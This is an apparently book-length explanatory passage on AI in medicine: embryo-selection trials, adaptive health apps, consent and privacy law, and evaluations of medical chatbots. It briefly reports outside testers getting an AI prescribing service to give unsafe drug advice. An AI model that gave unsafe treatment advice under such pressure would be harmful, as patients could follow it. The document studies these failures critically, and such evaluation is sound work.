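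Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* cites a 2023 review in which AI models predicted pregnancy from past records with 81.5% accuracy, against 51% for embryologists. Such figures can mislead, because much of the accuracy may come from telling younger women's embryos from older women's, while a clinic has to choose among embryos from the same woman. In *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection*, Lassen, Kragh and colleagues (2023) tested version 2 of iDAScore for Vitrolife on transferred embryos with known outcomes. Given one embryo that had succeeded and one that had failed, it would score the successful one higher 62% to 71% of the time, depending on the day of transfer, compared with 50% for guessing.

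*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) tested iDAScore in 1,066 women under 42 at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. An embryologist first recorded which embryo they would transfer to each woman. A computer then randomly assigned half the women to receive that embryo and half to receive the one with the highest AI score, even if the embryologist had chosen a different one. Neither the women nor their doctors knew which method had been used.

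This was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that a pregnancy rate up to five percentage points lower would be acceptable, so the AI would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay above −5. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the AI and 48.2% with embryologists, a difference of −1.7 points with an interval from −7.7 to 4.3. The AI therefore failed the test, but the trial didn't show that it was worse than embryologists, because the interval included zero. The live birth rate was also lower with the AI, at 39.8% compared with 43.5%.

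Illingworth and colleagues partly blame the trial's failure to show non-inferiority on the pregnancy rate in the embryologists' group, which was higher than the 35.4% they had planned for. This explains very little, because at the expected rate the interval around the same difference would still have reached about −7.4 points. The main problem was that they chose the trial's size assuming the AI would raise the pregnancy rate by five points. If it really lowers the rate by 1.7 points, they estimate that showing non-inferiority would take about 7,800 women.

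The AI and the embryologist also chose the same embryo for 66% of the women in the AI group. Any real difference in pregnancy rates must therefore come from the other third, where it would be about three times as large as in the whole group. Among women whose embryos were frozen before transfer, the pregnancy rate was 49.5% with the AI and 61.3% with the embryologist. Illingworth and colleagues could not explain this gap and think it may be chance, but a clinic that freezes most of its embryos has reason to worry.

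The AI did cut the average time taken to choose an embryo from 208 seconds to 21. Vitrolife paid for the trial, and its employees helped design it and write the report, so the disappointing result is unlikely to reflect bias against the product.

### The next trial, and the sales pitch

The FDA (2026) cleared another ranking tool, Embryo Predict, in May 2026. Its maker, Alife Health (2026), says that 440 patients at seven US clinics joined LOTUS, the trial behind the tool. Embryologists saw the AI's score but could overrule it, so the trial did not test an AI that decides alone.

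In LOTUS, pregnancy rates were 72.9% with the tool and 68.0% without it among 283 patients, according to Innolitics, which summarises FDA files. The trial met its standard for non-inferiority. But if the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 6 points worse to 15 points better. That would have failed the five-point limit that Illingworth and colleagues used, so LOTUS probably had a looser one. The analysis also left out more than a third of the people who enrolled. The trial is reasonable evidence that the tool does no great harm when an embryologist uses it, but not that it produces more pregnancies.

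*Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that ranking embryos can't change a patient's total chance of a birth if she keeps trying, because she will eventually receive every viable embryo. A better ranking could still spare her failed transfers and miscarriages.

Clinics already sell AI embryo selection without trial evidence that it works. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that one British group charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool, based on retrospective studies by its staff. Dutch clinics may not charge patients for unproven extras in insured care, and their success rates are no lower than Britain's. If the main benefit of AI selection is saving an embryologist three minutes, there seems little reason for patients to pay for it.

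### Choosing embryos by genetic score

Since 2019, companies have also offered to rank embryos by *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or the risk of a disease. The method is usually closer to ordinary statistics than to modern AI, but here too, software ranks the embryos and the parents get one choice.

The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos is:

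gain = E(n) × r × σ / √2

Here σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the trait in the population, and r is the correlation between the score and the trait. E(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average, as in the optimizer's curse. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because embryos from the same parents vary less than unrelated people do.

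For height, if σ is 6 cm and the score explains a quarter of the variation (r = 0.5), choosing the best of five embryos adds about 2.5 cm on average. Choosing from ten adds only another 0.8 cm. Most transfers fail, which reduces the gain. If only two of the five embryos could lead to a birth, the gain falls to 1.2 cm, the same as choosing between two.

Sellers have a better argument for screening embryos against disease. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) used a model in which people get a disease if their combined genetic and environmental liability passes a threshold. They found that rejecting only very high-risk embryos achieves little, but that picking the lowest-risk embryo can reduce the relative risk substantially. For a disease that affects 1% of people and a score that explains 10% of the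 variation in liability, choosing the best of five embryos cuts the risk to about 0.44%. A company can truthfully advertise that as a reduction of more than half, but about 180 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. If only two embryos could lead to a birth, the risk falls only to 0.67%. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, interpreted the same model as predicting few benefits.

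If the prediction is right and nothing else gets worse, sellers can fairly argue that even a small reduction in risk is worth having, because parents doing IVF have to choose an embryo anyway. Neither condition is certain. Many variants affect several traits, so selecting against one disease can raise the risk of another that nobody scored. According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, scores also predict best in people who resemble those in the original genetic studies. If r is half as large for a couple of different ancestry, the gain in height is also half as large. Part of a score's apparent accuracy can also come from differences between families, such as income, which don't help parents choose between siblings.

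No trial appears to have tested whether children born from embryos chosen with AI are healthier. A trial that measured heart disease would take half a century, and by then the companies that score embryos will have replaced their scores many times.

A child born from an embryo chosen with AI cannot consent to the choice. This puts more responsibility on the parents, who need honest figures before they decide. The lack of consent can't be a decisive objection, because no embryo consents to an embryologist's choice either, and the child would not exist if the parents had picked another embryo. Julian Koplin, a bioethicist at Monash University, argues in Dawn's *AI tools help choose best embryos for in vitro fertilisation* that clinics using AI to assess embryos should tell patients and ideally let them refuse.

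## Learning from the people being treated

To find out which of two migraine drugs works better for a particular woman, a system has to give her both and record what happens. Personalising her treatment therefore sometimes means giving her the drug that currently looks worse.

### Why the system has to try things

Records of untreated people can't replace testing a treatment. When researchers designed Oralytics, an app that sends people messages to improve their toothbrushing, they had brushing data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. That study sent no messages, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), so the researchers could learn from the data when people brushed badly, but not whether a message would help.

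Trying each treatment once and then keeping the more successful one can also go wrong. Suppose drug A stops 60% of a woman's migraines and drug B stops 80%. If she takes each drug once, there is a 12% chance that A works and B fails. A system that always chose the drug with the better record would then never give her B again, because B's recorded success rate would stay at zero and A's would stay above zero.

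*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap by choosing each treatment as often as it is likely to be the best one. Suppose A has stopped three of the four migraines the woman took it for, and B has stopped one of two. If the system began with no opinion about either drug, the plausibility of each possible success rate x is now proportional to:

for A: x³ × (1 − x)

for B: x × (1 − x)

A's curve peaks at 75%, while B's peaks at 50% and is broader because the system has less data on B. At the next migraine, the system draws one success rate at random from each curve and gives the drug with the higher draw. If it draws 62% for A and 71% for B, she gets B. She has a 29% chance of getting B, the drug that looks worse.

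If she takes B, its chance of being chosen next time rises to 40% if it works and falls to 17% if it fails. The system explores less as it gathers more data, so with ten times as much data in the same proportions (30 successes in 40 for A, 10 in 20 for B), B's chance would be only about 3%.

But this version counts every failure equally, whether the patient spends an afternoon in bed or has a stroke. A developer who wants to use the method with dangerous treatments has to make the reward account for the danger or, more safely, remove those treatments before the system starts.

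### The single-person trial

Doctors can answer the same kind of question with a single-person trial. To compare two blood-pressure tablets, a patient might take one for four weeks and the other for the next four, then repeat the eight-week cycle several times. A coin toss decides which tablet comes first in each cycle, so that stressful months don't always coincide with the same tablet. A pharmacist can make the tablets look alike, so that the patient's expectations don't affect the result.

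The first tablet may still be affecting the patient when the second period starts. The doctor can add a *wash-out*, a gap in which the patient takes neither tablet, or ignore the readings from the start of each period. A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it, and after five half-lives only about 3% is left.

Repeating the comparison makes a result due to luck less likely. With three pairs, one tablet would come out ahead every time in a quarter of trials even if the two were equally good. With six pairs, this would happen in only one in 32 trials.

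Many treatments don't suit this design. Someone who takes a drug to prevent heart attacks will probably have none in any four-week period, whichever tablet they take. An antibiotic that cures an infection in the first period leaves nothing to treat in the second, and the effects of a gene edit last into every later period. In a progressive disease such as pulmonary fibrosis, the patient tends to be worse in later periods whatever they take, which can hide the difference between two drugs.

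The design also works poorly when a person changes many things at once. Someone who starts a new diet, a new bedtime and three supplements on the same day can test only their combined effect. Ten yes-or-no changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, too many to try for a month each.

### What Bryan Johnson's measurements can't show

Bryan Johnson, an American technology entrepreneur, is probably the best-known person trying to slow his own ageing. He publishes his diet, exercise, sleep routine, supplements and drugs, along with many of his test results. He says he follows an algorithm based on his own measurements and published research. A team of doctors supervises his regimen, but people who copy it at home may have no such help.

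Johnson took rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for nearly five years. Doctors give it to kidney transplant patients, and it lengthens the lives of mice. He tried several schedules, including 5 to 10 mg a week and 13 mg every two weeks. In November 2024 he announced that he had stopped, and he reported skin infections, abnormal blood fats, raised glucose and a faster resting heart rate. His team had found no other cause, and changing the dose had not helped.

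Stopping was sensible, because infections, abnormal blood fats and raised glucose are known side effects of rapamycin, and a man without a transplant doesn't need the drug. But his measurements can't show that rapamycin caused the problems, because he was doing many other things at the same time. People also tend to stop a drug when their readings are at their worst, and such readings often improve anyway. And someone who tracks 100 unrelated markers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms.

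Johnson could test part of this by alternating between rapamycin and a placebo in random order. Glucose and resting heart rate change fairly quickly, and rapamycin has a half-life of about 62 hours, so a two-week wash-out would remove nearly all of it. He might reasonably refuse, though, to risk more infections to answer other people's questions.

No such trial could show whether five years of rapamycin lengthened or shortened his life. Nobody knows how he would have aged without it, and his programme's effect on ageing clocks is only a change in a surrogate measure. Even if the whole regimen works for him, his data can't show which parts matter or how often they would harm other people.

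### HeartSteps

Some researchers have built apps that make a random choice hundreds of times for each person. HeartSteps, a phone app, suggests short bursts of activity, such as a walk. Its first trial lasted 42 days, with five decision times a day. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) counts 7,770 possible decisions for 37 participants.

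In this design, called a *micro-randomised trial*, whether the person gets a suggestion is decided at random each time. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that the researchers compared people's activity in the 30 minutes after they did or didn't get a suggestion. The method suits a suggestion to walk because any effect should appear almost at once, but it can't show whether the app prevents heart disease.

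The second version of HeartSteps learned from its users, who had mildly raised blood pressure. At each of five daily decision times, the algorithm could only send a suggestion or nothing. Its reward was based on the number of steps the user took in the next half hour. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a form of Thompson sampling that updated its estimates every night, starting from the first trial's findings.

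An algorithm that counted only a message's effect in the next half hour might send so many that people would start to ignore them. The designers therefore had the algorithm keep a running total of recent messages, which shrank by 5% at each decision time. A message from yesterday counted about 77% as much as a new one, and a message from a week ago about 17%. When the total was high, the algorithm required a larger expected benefit to send another message.

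The algorithm also had fixed limits. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving. At other times, the 2019 design kept the chance of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80%. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of 91 users, gives the range as 20% to 80%. With a 20% minimum, someone who never responded would still get about one suggestion a day.

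These forced choices kept the algorithm learning as people changed and helped researchers judge other policies afterwards. Importance sampling divides by the probability of the recorded action, so a 20% minimum prevents any single decision from multiplying a record's weight by more than five. An unwanted walking suggestion does little harm, and the better data justify it. In a drug-dosing system, the same rule would select one dose in five despite good evidence that another option was better.

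### Oralytics, and what went wrong

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used an app for 70 days. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time. The algorithm's reward was based on brushing quality, with a deduction for prompts likely to make later ones less effective.

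Each person provided only 140 decisions, too few to learn much about that person, so the algorithm pooled everyone's data and updated one shared model every Sunday. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later used a simulation built from the trial to compare this approach with learning separately for each person. The shared model averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing, and separate learning averaged 69.4. An app can adapt its messages to someone's recent behaviour without learning much about how that person differs from everyone else.

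The team registered the design in advance and tried not to change the algorithm during the trial, because other scientists need to know exactly what was tested. The team therefore had to plan for faults. Every morning the system produced a schedule for the next 70 days, so that a phone could fall back on the last one it had received. If the algorithm could not produce a schedule, the system had a 50% chance of sending a prompt each time. It also left faulty data out of the weekly update.

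*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff checked every day that nobody was getting too many or too few prompts. Software emailed the engineers if the algorithm lost data or stopped working. These checks could catch malfunctions, but the researchers could not assess whether the algorithm had made good choices until the trial ended.

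The fallback plans were needed. The learning service failed for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two more days in January 2024, affecting 24. As more people joined, the algorithm requested data so often that another part of the system began to ignore the requests. This part also sent blank schedules to some phones because it did not wait long enough for the full ones. A separate fault made seven participants' data unusable.

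The app timed its prompts using the brushing times participants gave at enrolment, and many prompts came too late. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,808 half-days in which a person both received a prompt and brushed their teeth. In 47.6% of these, the person had already brushed when the prompt arrived. The software had done what its designers intended, so a check for crashes could not have revealed the poor timing.

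A follow-up trial now adjusts the timing to each person's habits and sends prompts with a fixed 50% chance. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59% of the planned prompt times fell within three hours before brushing, compared with 49% of the times people had provided themselves. The timing improved, but this doesn't yet show that anyone's teeth are healthier.

MiWaves, a similar app meant to help young adults use less cannabis, had a more worrying fault. On the first day of its trial in 2024, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not receive the updated list, so it assigned one person's treatment to another. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers fixed this within a day. The treatment was only a message, but the same mistake in a system that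 doses insulin could kill someone in that time.

Even software that works can appear to have learned something when it has not. When an algorithm chooses at random, a lucky run of results will sometimes push its estimates in one direction. To check for this, Trella and colleagues reran the Oralytics algorithm 500 times in simulations where prompts had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with the real trial.

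The evidence still suggested that evening prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. The apparent benefit of morning prompts for a similar group who had received more prompts was probably due to chance. Everyone in this trial received Oralytics, so it also can't show how much the app improved their brushing.

### When product improvement becomes research

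The Oralytics trial was clearly research. The US National Institutes of Health funded it, and a university ethics board approved the protocol and the consent procedure. But a company could put the same algorithm in a commercial app and describe its experiments as product improvement. The work would look much the same. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes using the data from one deployment to refine the next algorithm, as a company would to improve a product.

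The main US regulation, the *Common Rule*, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It protects living people if researchers interact with them or use private information that identifies them. The rule applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The FDA has separate rules for clinical studies of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A few states go further, such as Maryland, which applies the federal protections to all human research in the state.

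Elsewhere, a company that uses its own money to test diets on its users may fall outside all of these rules, as long as the FDA doesn't regulate its app as a medical device. The Common Rule doesn't cover Johnson's experiments on himself either, because he pays for them.

In 2012, for example, Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds to see whether the users' own posts would change. Researchers at Cornell University helped write up the results, but the university's ethics board decided that it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal that published the study later noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

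Defining research by the purpose of the work is a poor guide to the user's risk. If two companies try the same uncertain doses on their users, the danger is the same, even though the company that plans to publish is doing research and the other may not be. It is better to say that a system experiments on its users if it sometimes chooses an action partly to learn from it, as every system that explores does.

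The more a system explores for the benefit of others, the stronger the reason to ask the person being treated for permission first. In the migraine example, the woman who takes the less promising drug can benefit from the result at her next attack. In a pooled system such as Oralytics, a person on day 70 may receive a prompt whose result can help only later users.

Ethics review would bring in people who don't profit from the product. They would ask whether the developer had reduced the risks as far as possible, whether the remaining risks were reasonable, who would watch for harm and when the experiment would stop. They could refuse to let it start. A predetermined change control plan doesn't replace this review, because it covers changes to a device but not whether patients agreed to help test them.

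With *informed consent*, users would learn that they were in an experiment, what was uncertain, what might go wrong and what they could choose instead. They could leave without losing their ordinary care. A developer can't list every dose a learning system will choose, but can tell people the highest possible dose and how often the system may try an option it predicts will work less well. Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impractical without the waiver. Some studies of phone messages might meet these conditions, but a trial of uncertain insulin doses would not.

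### Should medicine learn from every patient?

Serious arguments support learning from every patient. Doctors already treat similar patients differently, often without knowing which treatment is better. A doctor who chooses treatments by coin toss and records the results usually needs ethics approval, while a doctor who chooses by habit does not, even though only the first produces useful evidence. Before the CAST trial, doctors routinely gave many heart patients drugs that turned out to be deadly.

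In 2013 the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Nancy Kass and their colleagues argued that patients have some obligation to contribute to this learning, since they benefit from what earlier patients contributed. They didn't think this obligation justified every experiment, and they put respect for patients' rights first.

The opposing case is that patients go to a doctor for help and have not agreed to take risks for strangers. Someone who uses an app to control a disease expects it to choose the dose most likely to be best for them. Giving them a different dose without telling them, even occasionally, takes advantage of that trust. They may also have no realistic way to refuse if their insurer pays for only one app.

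Limiting experiments to treatments that doctors already use doesn't fully resolve this. The SUPPORT trial randomly assigned 1,316 very premature babies to a lower or higher target for blood oxygen, both within the range doctors then used. In the lower-target group, 19.9% died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher-target group. A US regulator said the consent forms had not properly explained the risks. Defenders replied that doctors had not known which target was safer, and that babies outside the trial had done no better.

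The trial produced knowledge that probably saved other babies, but the parents were still entitled to know that the choice of target might affect whether their child lived. For most learning systems, this conflict is smaller than it sounds, because the developer can ask people whether they want to take part in the learning. An app could offer a fixed version to anyone who refuses, though the people who accept may differ from those who refuse.

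### Who protects the data

Learning from people also means keeping intimate records of them, and US law protects these records unevenly. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, along with companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover apps or wearables that people buy themselves. The same heart rate reading can therefore have much less legal protection on a watch maker's server than in a hospital's files.

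The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps that HIPAA does not. If someone obtains identifiable health data without the user's permission, the company must tell the people affected within 60 days. This applies even when the company itself shared the data. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug discount service accused of sharing users' health information with advertising companies. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. But the rule mostly requires companies to tell people after a breach. It doesn't stop a company from collecting more data than it needs, or from using the data in ways that users accepted without reading the terms.

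In Europe, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or research with safeguards. It covers apps as well as hospitals. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in 2025 and will mostly apply from 2029, will let researchers and companies request access to health records for approved purposes, including training algorithms. They will have to work in a secure system and may not use the data for advertising or to set insurance terms. Patients will be able to opt out, which gives them less control than if researchers had to ask first.

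When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let US users connect their medical records and fitness app data to the chatbot. OpenAI said it would keep these conversations separate from other chats and not use them to train its main models. Anthropic made a similar promise about training when it introduced health connections that month. These commitments are valuable, but they come mainly from the companies' own terms, which can change. HIPAA generally doesn't protect the copy of a record that a patient sends to a consumer app, though the hospital must still protect the original.

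People may not be paying much attention to the sharing of their data with third parties. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts that raised concerns about healthcare AI. Human oversight was a concern in 31.6% of them, and data sharing with third parties in less than 1%. The posts came from medical forums, so they don't represent patients in general, and people can't complain about data sharing they don't know about.

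### What can go wrong with the data

Removing names doesn't make health records anonymous. Dates of birth spread over 80 years and two sexes give about 58,400 combinations, so in a postal district of 10,000 people, roughly 84% of residents would be the only person with theirs. Anyone who knew a neighbour's date of birth could probably find the neighbour's record. Movement data can also identify people. In a 2018 study of 4,720 American adults, a program matched about 95% of them to their records using activity data and basic details such as age and sex. An attacker would first need named activity data for comparison, which an employer's fitness programme might have.

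*Secondary use* means using data for a purpose other than the one people gave it for. Readings that someone shares to get a safer insulin dose could also help an advertiser find people with diabetes. A company that promised to limit how it uses the data may also go out of business or be sold. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025 with data on about 15 million customers, and a new owner bought the data along with the business. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent, but this doesn't easily remove what a trained model has already learned from their data.

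Hettiarachchi points to two technical measures that help. Personal data stores let people control access to their own records, and *homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, so a server could work out an insulin dose without access to the patient's actual glucose level. Whether a company should be allowed to experiment with the dose is a separate question.

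Collecting less data about some groups is also risky, because the algorithm will then serve them worse. Hettiarachchi warns that diabetes simulators can contain assumptions about meals and activity that don't fit everyone. Learning from users' pooled data has a similar weakness. If 95% of users respond well to a treatment and 5% respond badly, a shared model that can't distinguish the two groups will recommend it to everyone.

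More data won't help if the sensor is less accurate for some people. Pulse oximeters, which shine light through a finger to estimate blood oxygen, tend to overestimate it in people with dark skin. In a 2020 study of hospital patients with apparently acceptable readings of 92% to 96%, a blood test showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A closed-loop system that adjusted the oxygen supply to keep the sensor's reading on target would give Black patients too little oxygen more often than white patients, while recording that it had hit the target.

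## Experiments with chatbots that give treatment advice

In most experiments with medical chatbots, nobody follows the advice. This makes the experiments cheap and safe, but it also means they can't show what would happen to someone who followed it.

### Telling people when to go to hospital

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health does this. The test ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, soon after OpenAI launched the product. According to the test log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini.

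The researchers wrote 39 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms alone and another that added measurements such as blood tests. Each version had 16 variants that differed in details such as the patient's race and sex, which made 1,248 prompts. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three doctors had agreed on the right answers.

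Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes this as the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. In the result that drew most attention, the chatbot's advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), but all 64 responses came from two scenarios. The chatbot made the error in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis. It made no such error in 128 responses about four more obvious emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction. Sixteen variants of one case provide less evidence than sixteen different patients would, so the test shows one emergency that the chatbot usually missed, one that it sometimes missed and four that it recognised every time.

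The chatbot's explanations are more informative than the percentage. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and blood tests in one version pointed to failing lungs, but the chatbot cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. In one ketoacidosis case it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis, which a test of diagnosis alone would have counted as a success, but then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

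ChatGPT Health also overestimated urgency. In four scenarios that needed only monitoring at home, 65% of its answers were too urgent, rising to 95% when the prompt contained no measurements. In borderline cases, its answer shifted 13% of the time when the prompt included a remark designed to influence the answer, and 3% of the time otherwise.

The most worrying fault may be in a safety feature, the crisis notice. When a user described suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind, the notice appeared in all 16 conversations without test results, but in none of 16 when the researchers added laboratory values and vital signs to the same scenario. Unlike an insulin pump's low-glucose cut-off, the notice depended on information that should have been irrelevant, since blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

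### How much of the failure comes from the test

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues object that the test resembled an exam. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message, could not ask clarifying questions and had to answer with a single letter. In their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 picked the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in ordinary prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

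This shows that forcing a model to answer with a letter can create an error. But when the same team ran 60 of the original cases through six models, some results favored the original prompt. The models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time with the original prompt and 78.7% when the patient wrote naturally and the model replied in prose. For the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, answers were not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time in prose.

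In every one of those prose errors, the chatbot advised getting care the same day. The graders had to place this advice on the four-point scale and counted it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Sixty percent of the prose answers also told patients to go to hospital if something they checked turned out badly. The safety of that advice depends on the patient checking properly. In ordinary use, a chatbot could ask the patient and use the reply, but both teams tested single messages.

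The objection is valid for the 52% figure, which does not reliably apply to chatbots in general, but it does not show that chatbots are safe at triage. A doctor reviewed 23 of the prose answers, chosen to include many hard cases, and rated 20 as safe.

Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers. These included all 23 in which they failed to treat a psychiatric emergency as one.

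### Wrong advice and missing advice

Treatment involves many decisions, unlike triage, which involves one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, altering them to protect the patients. For each case they listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three doctors rated every action. A chatbot makes an error of *commission* if it recommends something harmful, and an error of *omission* if it leaves out something the patient needs. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

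One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and involving her cancer specialist before she receives any more. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error of commission by recommending that she receive the dose, more slowly and with protective drugs.

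Such errors were in the minority. The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that consult medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. All the models did worse when the researchers added details that should have made no difference.

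The grading may overcount omissions because it was strict about actions that an answer implied without stating. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. The grading may also miss some omissions, because eight language models generated the list of possible actions before doctors reviewed it, and an action that every model overlooked may be missing.

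The difference between recommending something harmful and omitting something necessary matters more when nobody supervises, because only the user can catch the error. A user can look up a dangerous drug or ask a pharmacist about it, but has no reason to suspect that the advice left out a kidney test needed before starting a drug.

### What people do with the advice

We also can't infer from a model's score how well people will do when they use it. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out its good recommendations. Adding all its recommendations to their own plans would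 have raised their scores above the AI's.

The participants were doctors reading well-organised case descriptions. Patients have to decide which symptoms to mention, and they usually know less about which parts of the answer matter, so the doctors' results don't show how lay users would perform.

Ordinary test cases can miss other failures. Hashem Zikry, an emergency doctor who works for an AI health company, said in the Los Angeles Times that outside testers got an AI prescribing service to give unsafe drug advice.

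### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Unlike most chatbots, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has been studied in conversations with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE between April and November 2025, each up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received a transcript and a summary of the chat. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it.

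A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The doctor had to step in if there was a risk of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, or if the patient asked to stop. Straight after the chat, the same doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors added something three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one corrected AMIE about the date of an operation, and one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The last case resembles the omissions in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, except that a doctor was present to supply the missing advice.

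Although there were no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. It could also be higher in other patients, because the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and knew that a doctor was watching.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of patients and ranked it first for 56%. But for 52 of the 98 patients in the analysis, the eventual diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the clinician had usually received AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses used to grade it.

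Doctors who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. This is a respectable result, since the clinicians, unlike AMIE, could examine the patient and read the medical records. But nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings don't measure how they would have affected patients.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, which had no comparison group. The team also switched to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations, so the study did not test one fixed system. It provides fair evidence that AMIE can interview selected patients while a doctor watches, but it can't show what would happen if AMIE treated them without a doctor present. Brodeur and colleagues note that earlier studies give no grounds for relying on patients for oversight.

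### When the grader becomes part of the treatment

Doctors can't read everything medical chatbots write, so developers often use a second language model to grade the first. Wu and colleagues did this, and their grader agreed with doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that once a team uses the grader's scores to choose a version or train a model, the grader is helping to shape the care patients receive.

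In one example, a doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if his chest pain returns, but an AI scribe, a program that writes up patient visits, leaves this out of its note. The grader's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, so the note passes.

Suppose the team is choosing between two prompts for the scribe. With prompt A, 10 notes in 100 contain a mistake the grader can detect, and 2 others omit an emergency instruction, which the grader misses. With prompt B, the figures are 5 and 8. The grader passes 90 notes from A and 95 from B, so the team picks B and, without retraining anything, quadruples the dangerous omissions.

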